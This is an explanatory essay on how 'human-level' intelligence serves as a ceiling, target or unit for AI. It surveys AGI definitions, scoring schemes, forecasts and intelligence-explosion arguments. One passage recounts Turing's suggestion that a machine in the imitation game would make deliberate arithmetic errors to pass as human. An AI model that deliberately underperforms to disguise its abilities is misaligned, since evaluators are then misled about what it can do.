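# Is human intelligence a ceiling, a target or a moving reference point for machine intelligence?

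## What "human level" means and the three jobs it is given

Human-level artificial intelligence means machine performance equal to that of people, on one stated task or over a range of tasks. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2018) writes that human-level performance was clearly the inspiration when AI started, and that this goal probably attracted most researchers for the first sixty years. Companies now plan around human-level AI, and forecasters try to predict when it will arrive. People disagree about whether the human level is a limit machines cannot pass, a goal they have to reach before they matter, or a convenient reference point that shifts as machines and people change.

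The phrase "human level" needs care because a machine can outperform people at a task without anyone calling it intelligent. A pocket calculator, for example, beats every living person at arithmetic. The first chatbots built on large language models, programs that learn to predict the next word of a text, were clumsy and often wrong, but they would attempt almost anything a user typed. George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), explains this difference by separating breadth, the range of tasks a system can do, from level, how well it does them. A narrow system does one kind of task, however well. IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, but, as Adams, Arel and colleagues note in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), it could not apply that skill to another problem unless people substantially reprogrammed it. A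 general system handles many different kinds of tasks, including ones nobody built it for.

In *Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) used the two dimensions as the axes of a grid and placed the AI systems of the time in it.

| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | none given | calculator software | computing with people in the loop |
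| 1, Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of 1971 | ChatGPT |
| 2, Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | none |
| 3, Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | none |
| 4, Virtuoso | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue | none |
| 5, Superhuman | better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | none |

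The grid does not fully explain why a calculator does not count. A program that outperforms everyone at a single task should sit at level 5, beside AlphaFold, but Morris and colleagues put the calculator at level 0. The judgement must therefore rest on something besides breadth and level. One candidate is the AI effect, the habit of no longer counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it.

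Not everyone agrees that both dimensions matter. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language", which amounts to saying that breadth alone is enough. Morris and colleagues reply that a model that writes code or does mathematics unreliably is general but not yet good enough.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the usual name for a general system at about human level. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell traces the term's popularity to researchers of the late 1990s and early 2000s who felt that projects such as Deep Blue had narrowed their field. Companies define "about human level" differently. OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, while Google's definition, as Fletcher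 and Khan report in *Pathways to AGI* (2026), requires only that AI be at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. Given these differences, it is not surprising that researchers disagreed when OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that AGI might have arrived.

A machine is superhuman at a task if it does that task better than the best people. A superintelligence is a general system that is far better than the best people in nearly every field. A calculator is therefore superhuman at arithmetic but far from superintelligent. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) quotes a similar definition of superintelligence from the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

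### Ceiling, target, unit

People give the human level three jobs. As a ceiling, it is the most that machines can achieve, either at all or with current methods. As a target, it is what machines must reach to count as intelligent or to have large effects. As a unit of measure, it is a familiar reference point for stating results. Engineers similarly rate motors in horsepower without assuming that a motor can do no more than a horse or should resemble one.

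These are different kinds of claim, and they need different evidence. A single machine that beats everyone at a task shows that human ability is not a ceiling for that task. It doesn't settle whether machines must match people at every task before they matter. Using human level as a unit of measurement is a convention, so it can be useful or misleading but hardly false.

People can treat human level as a target, a unit of measurement or a ceiling without accepting the other two, and some do. Ben Goertzel, a founder of AGI research, once proposed as a target a robot that enrols at a university, takes the classes and gets its degree. He also told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point", and he and his fellow pioneers fully expected machines to pass it. Adams and colleagues adopt human-level general intelligence as their goal but doubt its use as a unit, because human abilities vary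 so much, they write, that a comprehensive, fine-grained measure of progress is practically impossible. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) keeps people as the reference for scoring machines, provided that each score refers to the whole distribution of human performance, and its proposal implies neither a limit nor a goal. Someone may also accept only the ceiling, believing that a machine which learns from human writing will never write better than people do, but that a cheap, tireless machine of middling ability will upend the economy long before it equals anyone's best.

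Calling the human level a target can mean predicting that machines must reach it to matter, or advising researchers to aim at it. Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, disputes the prediction. He argues that a new technology often transforms a whole process instead of doing what people did, so whether it has human-level abilities may be no guide to its usefulness. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) is worried about the advice. If human-level AI leads firms to automate labour when they could have augmented it, he argues, wealth and power may concentrate, and those without power may have no way to improve their position. He calls this the Turing Trap.

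What a ceiling rules out also depends on how "human-level" is defined. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* proves that an AI system that is both accurate and trusted cannot be a human-level reasoner. The paper counts a system as human-level only if it does at least as well as people on every instance of a task, so one problem that a person can provably solve and the system cannot is enough to disqualify it. A system could fail that standard and still be far better than people on average.

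### From the imitation game to the employment test

The mathematician Alan Turing gave the comparison its best-known form in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He thought the question of whether machines can think was "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Then a machine takes the man's part, and the test is whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before. Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying them after five minutes.

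Turing saw that the imitation game put machines at a disadvantage. A man pretending to be a machine would do badly, because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away. Similarly, a machine might fail to imitate a man but still do something that deserves to be called thinking, even if it is "very different from what a man does". Turing called this objection very strong, and answered only that it need not trouble us if a machine does play the game well. On this reading, the game can provide evidence that a machine is intelligent, but very little evidence that it is not.

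Arithmetic causes trouble in the other direction, because a machine can be too accurate to pass as human. An interrogator could unmask it by setting it sums, and Turing replied that a machine programmed for the game would make deliberate mistakes. In one of the paper's sample exchanges, the answer to 34,957 plus 70,764 comes after a pause of about thirty seconds and is wrong by a hundred, though Turing doesn't comment on the error. Lowering its performance to the human level helps the machine disguise itself, but this is a strange requirement for a measure of intelligence.

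*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) distinguishes human-like intelligence, which works by processes comparable to ours, from human-level intelligence, which achieves comparable results by any means. Either can occur without the other. Turing's game tests for human-like conversation as a sign of something more general.

Turing did not treat the human level as a ceiling. Gödel's theorem and related results show that any given machine must fail on some questions, and some critics concluded that the human mind is superior to all machines. Turing answered that nobody had proved the human intellect free of such limits. He added that a person might be cleverer than some particular machine, but "there might be other machines cleverer again, and so on".

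In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI, proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", according to passages reproduced in Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*. AI programs must be able to do the jobs people ordinarily do, and the fraction of jobs that machines can do acceptably measures progress. The human level is thus both the target and the unit of measurement. To colleagues who would call the test far too difficult, Nilsson replied, "Just what do you think human-level AI means?" His sample of jobs, which includes financial examiner, roofer's helper, paralegal, dishwasher, and marriage and family counselor, came from an official list of more than 1,500, according to his lecture slides *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008).

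In the abstract that Adams and colleagues quote, Nilsson argues for general, educable systems that can learn any of the thousands of jobs people do, rather than a separate machine for each occupation. According to MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013), he went on to require only that machines be able to automate a job, whether or not any employer uses them to do so, partly because many of today's jobs will disappear, as the making of buggy whips did.

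The employment test improves on the imitation game because a machine doesn't have to hide its strengths to pass. MIRI, a research institute concerned with advanced AI, suggests making the test concrete with a vocational exam for each job, but concedes that probably no single human could pass the exams for any long list of jobs. A machine that passed them all would surpass every individual person, even if it only matched the people who do each job.

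### Which people?

"Human level" is ambiguous because people's abilities vary. It could refer to at least four levels: the average adult, the expert, the best person, or all humanity working together. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), a survey of experts, defined its milestone as a machine that could carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human. One of the experts replied that they could not say what a typical human was.

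Even the "average adult" has to be defined. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes testing a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education on the same tasks as the machine, under the same conditions. That choice is defensible, but it leaves out everyone with less schooling. Morris and colleagues instead define their percentiles relative to adults who already have the relevant skill, so for writing English they count only people fluent in English.

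The two averages, the median of all adults and the median of adults who have the relevant skill, are easy to confuse. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes AGI as median human level on most cognitive tasks and equates this with the "Competent" level in the grid. The difference matters little for reading a bus timetable, but it matters for translating Latin, because the median adult cannot do it at all and the median Latinist does it well. A machine that translated like a student with a year of Latin would be well above the first median and well below the second.

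Genewein and colleagues set an unusually high bar for superintelligence, the top mark on the scale. A superintelligent system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. The technology is restricted because experts with unlimited tools could first build a superintelligence and then let it do the work. The range from the median adult to this imaginary research field is enormous, and a forecast that machines will "pass the human level" means little until the forecaster picks a point within it.

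The choice already affects published results. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* reports that specialists average about 70 per cent on one set of PhD-level science questions and the best models score 85 to 88 per cent, but that in tests of AI agents the best systems reach only 50 to 70 per cent of human performance. These results conflict partly because the tasks differ and partly because of the people tested, who are often whoever was easy to recruit, such as graduate students.

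### Where the positions divide

Five positions recur in arguments about the human level. Some researchers would keep it as the target because it gives a broad goal to a field that tends to settle for narrow systems. Others expect machines to pass it without stopping. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to plateau at or near human intelligence, at least when AI systems work in collectives. Sceptics about superintelligence answer that there may be little headroom between the best human performance on a task and the best possible performance.

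A more radical view is that there is no single scale of intelligence on which to place a human level. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) treats human intelligence as itself specialised. Its example is Magnus Carlsen, who may be the greatest chess player of all time but is no match for the best computers. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) calls "human-level intelligence" a "sociological comparison" with no formal property behind it. The remaining position is that machines matter before they match people. The usual term here is transformative AI, meaning AI that affects society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, whether or not it matches human intelligence.

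Much of the disagreement is about three questions. Does a machine that learns from people inherit their limits? Can researchers measure human performance well enough to compare a machine with it? And does the standard stay fixed when better tools and schooling raise what people can do and people revise what they count as intelligence?

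## The case for keeping the human level as the target

Many researchers would keep the human level as the target for AI, partly because there is no other example to aim at. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) calls people "the only existing example of general intelligence". Without people as a reference, developers would have to decide from scratch which abilities a general system needs and how much of each.

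The human level is also a practical target, because a machine that equals people at a job could take over that job. Employers and governments can therefore learn something from parity with workers that they could not learn from a score on an invented scale. Nilsson's employment test relies on this reasoning. But the reasoning supports a somewhat different target from matching people at mental tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish AGI from what they call Replacement AI, which does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. AGI in their sense could match an educated adult at every mental task but be unable to do physical work, or cost more to run than the adult's salary. They do not offer their measurement as a direct predictor of automation.

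Finally, people know roughly what other people can do, so "as good as a competent adult" means more to them than "61 on an index". This helps public debate, but the intuition comes from experience with people, and *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) notes that people who do well on one broad ability tend to do well on the others. A stranger who can prove theorems can almost certainly also remember what you said yesterday, but the same inference can fail badly for a machine.

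### A well-educated adult in ten parts

Hendrycks and colleagues try to turn the human target into a number. They define AGI as a system whose mental abilities are at least as versatile and proficient as those of a well-educated adult. Versatility and proficiency correspond to breadth and depth, the two dimensions of the grid that Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in *Levels of AGI* in 2023. That grid left breadth rather vague. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd points out that Hendrycks and colleagues replace its "wide range" of tasks with a list.

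The list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, the leading account of how human mental abilities fit together. Psychologists built the model using factor analysis. They gave people many different tests, looked at which scores rose and fell together, and inferred that those tests draw on a common ability. Over a century of this work produced a hierarchy with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities, such as spatial scanning, at the bottom. Almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow the model, at least implicitly.

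Hendrycks and colleagues derived ten broad abilities from the model and gave each a weight of 10 per cent. They divided each ability into narrower ones, each with its own share of the points. For each narrower ability, they described tasks like those psychologists give people. General knowledge, for example, consists of common sense, science, social science, history and culture, at 2 per cent each. The points add up to an AGI score, and 100 per cent means AGI.

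| Ability (10 points each) | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | put a short list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
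| Long-term memory storage | recall a grocery list from an earlier conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | list many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | find the path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | say whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | copy as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

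The profile of scores across abilities is more informative than the total score. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories, a combination that hardly ever occurs in people.

Newer models have long since overtaken GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57 per cent score is a poor guide to the AI of late 2026. In August 2026, the website that Hendrycks and colleagues keep for the definition still listed scores only for those two models. Anyone could score a newer model, because the definition describes tasks and does not prescribe a fixed set of questions, but this also means that two graders may disagree.

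The standard is also higher than "well-educated adult" suggests. A score of 100 per cent represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list, and Hendrycks and colleagues say they don't mean someone with a college degree. One sample question asks for which value of *k* the integral of *kxe*<sup>−2*x*</sup> from zero to infinity equals 1. Many graduates would fail it, and some of those who passed would lose points on rhythm, so even this careful version of the human level describes an uncommon person.

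### Whether strengths make up for gaps

Adding up the ten scores treats a point gained in one ability as making up for a point lost in another, an assumption Fourati calls compensability. An arithmetic mean always relies on this assumption, while a geometric mean, which multiplies *n* scores and takes the *n*th root, mostly does not.

GPT-4's general knowledge shows how much depends on the choice. As percentages of the points available, its scores were 100 for common sense, science, social science and history, and 0 for culture. The arithmetic mean is 80. The geometric mean is strictly zero, because anything multiplied by zero is zero. Fourati avoids this collapse by replacing the zero with a floor of one millionth, which gives

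(1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.000001)<sup>1/5</sup> ≈ 0.063,

or about 6 per cent. The same five scores therefore average 80 or 6.

The figure of 6 depends entirely on the floor, and a floor of one hundredth would have given about 40. Hendrycks and colleagues also award only whole points, with a maximum of two for culture, so GPT-4 may know a little about culture despite scoring zero.

The right mean depends on what the scores are for. In a pub quiz, four excellent rounds make up for a terrible one, so the arithmetic mean ranks the teams correctly. If a job needs all five kinds of knowledge at every step, being very bad at one can make the other four useless, and the geometric mean is a better warning of that weakness.

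Fourati puts both means on one scale, using the generalised mean of the scores *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>*n*</sub>:

*M*<sub>*p*</sub> = ((*s*<sub>1</sub><sup>*p*</sup> + … + *s*<sub>*n*</sub><sup>*p*</sup>) / *n*)<sup>1/*p*</sup>

With *p* = 1 this is the arithmetic mean, and as *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean. Lower values penalise gaps more and more severely, until only the weakest score counts. Fourati's own measure averages the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. On the ten abilities, GPT-4 drops from 27 to 7 and GPT-5 from 58 to 24. (Fourati uses a total of 58 for GPT-5 instead of 57.)

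Fourati supports GPT-5's score of 24 per cent by noting that it is closer than 58 per cent to the model's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, where two versions of the model scored roughly 10 and 18 per cent. This argument seems weak, because a share of puzzles solved and a share of human ability are different quantities, and there is no reason to expect them to agree.

Strict averages also give odd results for people. Someone blind from birth would presumably score zero on visual processing, so their plain geometric mean across the ten abilities would also be zero, yet nobody would conclude that they lacked general intelligence. A missing ability seems to matter when it blocks the rest. Losing memory storage is more likely to do that than losing sight, because a worker who can't retain anything never gets better at the job. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this point,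 writing that a system that scored 90 per cent overall but zero for memory storage would have a form of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile beside the total. They also warn that engineers can disguise the gap by feeding a model its entire history each time, though they think this fails once a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context.

All of this assumes that tests designed for people measure the same abilities in machines, which is a separate problem.

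### The claim that machines have already arrived

If the human level is the target, machines may have already reached it. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that they have, in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in Nature in February. The four, who work in philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and data science, start from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do.

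Much of their case consists of removing requirements. Erika Johnson, in the University of California's account of the essay, explains that general intelligence need not be perfect or cover every field, since no individual person's does. Nor does it have to work like a human brain or exceed human abilities. Chen and colleagues then sort the evidence into three tiers:

- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
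- **Expert level:** gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

They judged that the leading language models of early 2026 had reached the first two tiers, and few people ever reach the third. Johnson's evidence for the lowest tier is a March 2025 experiment in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they correctly identified the actual humans.

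The tiers rest on a rule of fairness, that we should ask no more of a machine than of a person. We credit other people with intelligence because of what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and Chen and colleagues want the same treatment for machines. Under this rule, inventing facts doesn't disqualify language models, since people have false memories. Models also need far more examples than children do, but Chen and colleagues reply, in a passage that Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reproduces, that a chess master who needed ten years to learn is as good as one who needed one year.

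The rule is attractive but harder to apply evenly than it sounds. A contributor to *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, accepts that no person has mastered every discipline, but points out that no person has a model's memory, data or energy supply either. If we excuse machines from what no individual can do, perhaps we should also discount what they do with resources no individual has. Chen and colleagues could answer that the definition concerns what a system can do, not what it consumes. That would be consistent, but the definition would then compare only results, without putting the machine and the person in the same position.

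Daniel Story, also writing on Daily Nous, finds an inconsistency in the definition. Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do. But when critics object that some human cognitive tasks involve controlling a body, Chen and colleagues call the demand for a body an "anthropocentric bias" and mention a disembodied alien who communicates by radio. Story agrees that such an alien might be intelligent, but it wouldn't meet a definition based on human tasks, because it couldn't do some of them.

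Story's criticism seems correct, though its effect is limited. The phrase "almost all" leaves room to drop a few tasks, and Hendrycks and colleagues also leave out motor skills. But they announce that exclusion in advance, because they want to measure the mind and not its actuators. Someone who uses people to draw up the list of tasks can't later remove one for being too human. Yann LeCun goes further and calls human-based definitions in general inconsistent.

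### Look-up tables and black boxes

The philosopher Tim Maudlin argues on Daily Nous that performance does not prove intelligence. A look-up table that stored a suitable reply to every possible input could in principle do any task that a person can do through a keyboard. Maudlin says nobody would call the table intelligent, although its programmers were intelligent.

This example refutes the definition of intelligence as behaviour. It is a weaker objection to the claim that behaviour is good evidence of intelligence, because nobody could build the table. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words there are about 10<sup>94</sup> possible strings of twenty words, and the observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. A system of ordinary size that answers well across that range must be doing something other than looking up replies. Maudlin considers the table's size irrelevant because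 the example is conceptual. He adds that language models prove that an unintelligent system with generally good outputs can be much smaller than the universe. But they prove this only if they are unintelligent, which is in dispute.

Maudlin has a better argument about evidence. When we infer intelligence from behaviour, we are looking for the best explanation, so we should use everything we know. A shopper can usually recognise fruit at a glance, but one who knows that many people have been making imitation fruit should look more closely. Language models have trained on enormous amounts of human writing, so a good answer may have been drawn from that writing rather than worked out. This seems a legitimate reason to hold machines to a stricter standard than people by testing them on questions that are new to them.

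In *AI and the human mind*, a reply published in Nature, the pharmacologist Alfredo Vannacci (2026) denies that human intelligence and language models are at all alike. Our concept of intelligence comes from human intelligence, a natural phenomenon whose causes we do not fully understand. Engineers built language models, and we know that they work by statistically predicting the next piece of text. Vannacci thinks this principle is enough to explain what the models do without appealing to understanding, so establishing AGI would require behaviour that the known mechanism cannot fully explain.

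That test looks impossible to pass. A computer's mechanism fully accounts for everything it does, so the test would exclude every machine that people understand, however capable, even though Vannacci allows that AGI is possible in principle. It would also exclude humans if neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely, yet people would still be intelligent. Besides, "predicts the next piece of text" describes the task a model is trained on but not what it learned in order to do that task well. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, argue that people who dismiss models as "just next-token predictors" need to justify that view further.

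The more troublesome objection for Chen and colleagues concerns behaviour. In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that strong test results are poor evidence of flexibility in unfamiliar situations, the quality they say the term AGI was coined to describe. They cite Loru and colleagues (2025), who had people and language models rate the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The final ratings often matched, but where the evidence was thin or mixed, people frequently lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while the models tended to give a confident verdict. A test that scored only the ratings would have missed this difference. The models in that comparison are now old, and later ones may do better, but a target that requires matching humans on "the same tasks" still has to include knowing when not to answer.

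### How high the bar is

People who accept the human level as the target can still disagree by decades about when machines will reach it, because they define that level differently. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* describes a September 2026 exchange about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived", and Gary Marcus answered that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester faults Huang for never defining AGI. Marcus had helped write the definition in Hendrycks and colleagues' paper, but Forrester faults him for arguing instead from ten requirements in a bet, several of which look more like superintelligence.

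Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, distinguishes minimal AGI from full AGI. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including inventing scientific theories and composing symphonies, and Legg expected it three to six years after minimal AGI. Minimal AGI is, if anything, an easier target than the 2023 grid's "Competent" level, which requires median performance among adults who already have the relevant skill.

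Legg has since become more confident. *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (Digg, November 2026) reports that he provisionally put the chance at 65 per cent, with about thirteen months left. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) gives much later dates. Its panel forecast when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting events.

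A newspaper could report either forecast as a date for human-level AI, but one person could consistently hold both. Legg's bar concerns typical people at typical tasks, while the panel's concerns people near the top of their professions. The word "every" raises the panel's bar further, because the date depends on the last occupation in which machines meet it. This is Fourati's strictest average again, in which only the lowest score counts. If machines had a 99 per cent chance of meeting the bar by some year in each of a hundred occupations, independently, the chance that they met it in all of them would be only 37 per cent. Real occupations are not independent, so the effect is smaller, but it still makes the date later.

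The bar probably does not explain the whole gap, since the forecasters differ too. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous eighteen months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. This gives some reason to suspect that the panel's medians are too late, though an eighteen-month record is limited evidence about 2050.

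Demis Hassabis, another founder of DeepMind, is a clearer example of how the forecaster affects the date. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis expects AGI, which he defines as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, in two to three years. To pass his proposed "Einstein Test", a system that knew only what people knew in 1911 would have to derive general relativity. Almost nobody alive in 1911 could have done that. This bar is far above Legg's minimum, yet Hassabis's date is much closer to Legg's than to the panel's. Finding out how much of the gap comes from the bar would require asking the same forecasters both questions.

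## The case that machines will pass the human level without stopping

Turing expected machines to keep improving after they reached the human level. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for the BBC radio programme The '51 Society, he said that machine thinking, once started, would probably soon outstrip our "feeble powers". He added that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another.

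In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good argued that machines could keep improving past the human level by designing their successors. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Good called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

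This argument has a small gap. The machine is by definition a better designer than any person, but that doesn't mean it can design something better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) fills the gap in *The Singularity*. If people built the machine, it is one of the machines that people can design, and a better designer could improve on the best of those. It remains to be shown that there is a range of intelligence above ours and that people can build the first machine in it.

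### Where people stand on the scale

Einstein looks like the top of the scale of intelligence partly because people mostly compare themselves with other people. In *My Childhood Role Model*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) redraws the scale to include a mouse and a chimpanzee, which puts the "village idiot" and Einstein almost side by side, with a long empty stretch beyond them. Yudkowsky places the two men close together because both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and Einstein's brain has at most some minor genetic differences.

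Nick Bostrom described a similar path in a 2015 TED talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, saying that the "train doesn't stop at Humanville Station." Developers would need many years of hard work to build AI at the level of a mouse, many more to reach a chimpanzee, and more again to reach the "village idiot." But "a few moments later" the AI would be beyond Ed Witten, a leading physicist.

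The picture is hard to argue with because it has no units. When Yudkowsky showed it at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky was measuring the distance between brain designs, and on that measure Hofstadter was wrong. But in his talk, Bostrom also compares Witten's brain with that of Kanzi, an ape who had mastered 200 symbols, and calls the two "basically the same thing", separated by relatively minor changes. If minor changes can turn a user of broken branches into a builder of missiles, similar brains can have very different abilities. We can therefore infer little from the similarity between Einstein's brain and the village idiot's about how far apart their abilities are, and even less about how much work developers would need to get a machine from one to the other, which is what Bostrom's prediction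 depends on.

The picture does support the weaker claim that Einstein is probably far from the top of the scale. Bostrom has argued elsewhere that we are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", and that we filled that niche because we got there first. If somewhat duller ancestors could have started a civilisation, they would have done so. Evolution did not shape us for science either. Yudkowsky points out that people, despite having trillions of synapses, need their full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper.

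It is less clear that humans are close to the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation. *Homo sapiens* lived for a hundred thousand years or more before anyone farmed, so something besides brains, perhaps climate or a lack of accumulated culture, must have held civilisation back. People may have been clever enough for most of that time. But the argument requires only that human intelligence is not the maximum possible. The human brain had to fit through a birth canal and run on food, and it would be a strange coincidence if the best brain to evolve under those limits were also the best possible thinker of any kind.

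### Neurons and electronics

Machines do not have those limits. Bostrom's talk compares the parts of a brain with those of a computer. The table below adds signal speeds from *Scales*, a book chapter about running emulated brains on computers, and power figures from Erdil (2024), *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*. The H100 is an Nvidia chip for AI.

| | Brain | Electronics |
|---|---|---|
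| Signalling rate | about 200 times a second for a neuron | a billion times a second or more for a transistor |
| Signal speed | 0.5 to 120 metres a second | about half the speed of light, or 150 million metres a second |
| Size | has to fit inside a skull | can fill a warehouse |
| Memory | grows only through learning | 80 gigabytes on one H100, and engineers can add more chips |
| Copying | impossible, so each person learns from the beginning | minutes |
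| Power | 20 watts | 700 watts for one H100 |

Copying may be the most important row in the table. A physicist needs twenty years or more of education, and nobody can copy that knowledge into another person's brain. A language model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) fits in a file of about 350 gigabytes, at two bytes per parameter. A connection of ten gigabits a second can transfer that file in under five minutes. A company that trains one expert system can therefore run as many copies of it as its computers can handle.

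The first row invites the conclusion that machines think five million times faster than people. They don't, and Erdil explains why. A single tick of a chip's clock does very little useful work. A language model produces each token, a word or piece of a word, through a long series of matrix multiplications, and each layer of the model has to wait for the result of the layer before. A multiplication that uses the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds, and a model with 100 layers needs about 200 of them in sequence:

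200 × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens a second.

Erdil estimated that the models of early 2024 wrote about twenty times faster than a quick typist. Computers multiply whole numbers more than ten billion times faster than people do. An engineer who commented on the post said that chips built around a single model could run it about a million times faster than a brain, though they would need thousands of times as much hardware. Erdil doubted this, because signals take time to cross that much silicon. So the clock-speed figures are better evidence of what engineers might eventually build than of how fast any existing model thinks.

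Faster thought is also not necessarily better thought. A mathematician can prove theorems in a year that she couldn't prove in an afternoon, but a chimpanzee would prove none in a thousand years. If a machine already thought as well as a person, the physical comparison gives good reason to expect that engineers could make it faster and run many copies. Chalmers's argument concerns the separate question of whether anyone can build a machine that thinks better than we do.

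### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers defines three levels. AI is at least as intelligent as the average person. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then has three premises:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

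It follows that there will be AI++. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Every premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to build other intelligent systems, such as a war, an energy shortage or a decision not to build them.

Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. Critics can answer that evolution may have needed enormous luck or a history too complex to repeat. They can also doubt that a simulated brain would have a mind, but Chalmers avoids this dispute by measuring intelligence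 only by behaviour. In 2010 he wrote that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him. Just over half that time has passed, and researchers are already arguing about whether human-level AI has arrived, so the first premise is now probably the least controversial.

The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible, because doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Brain simulation isn't extendible either, because beyond some point greater accuracy only reproduces the same brain. Programs and learning algorithms are extendible, since programmers have improved almost every one they have written. The systems now closest to the human level are products of machine learning, so on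 this point the evidence favours Chalmers.

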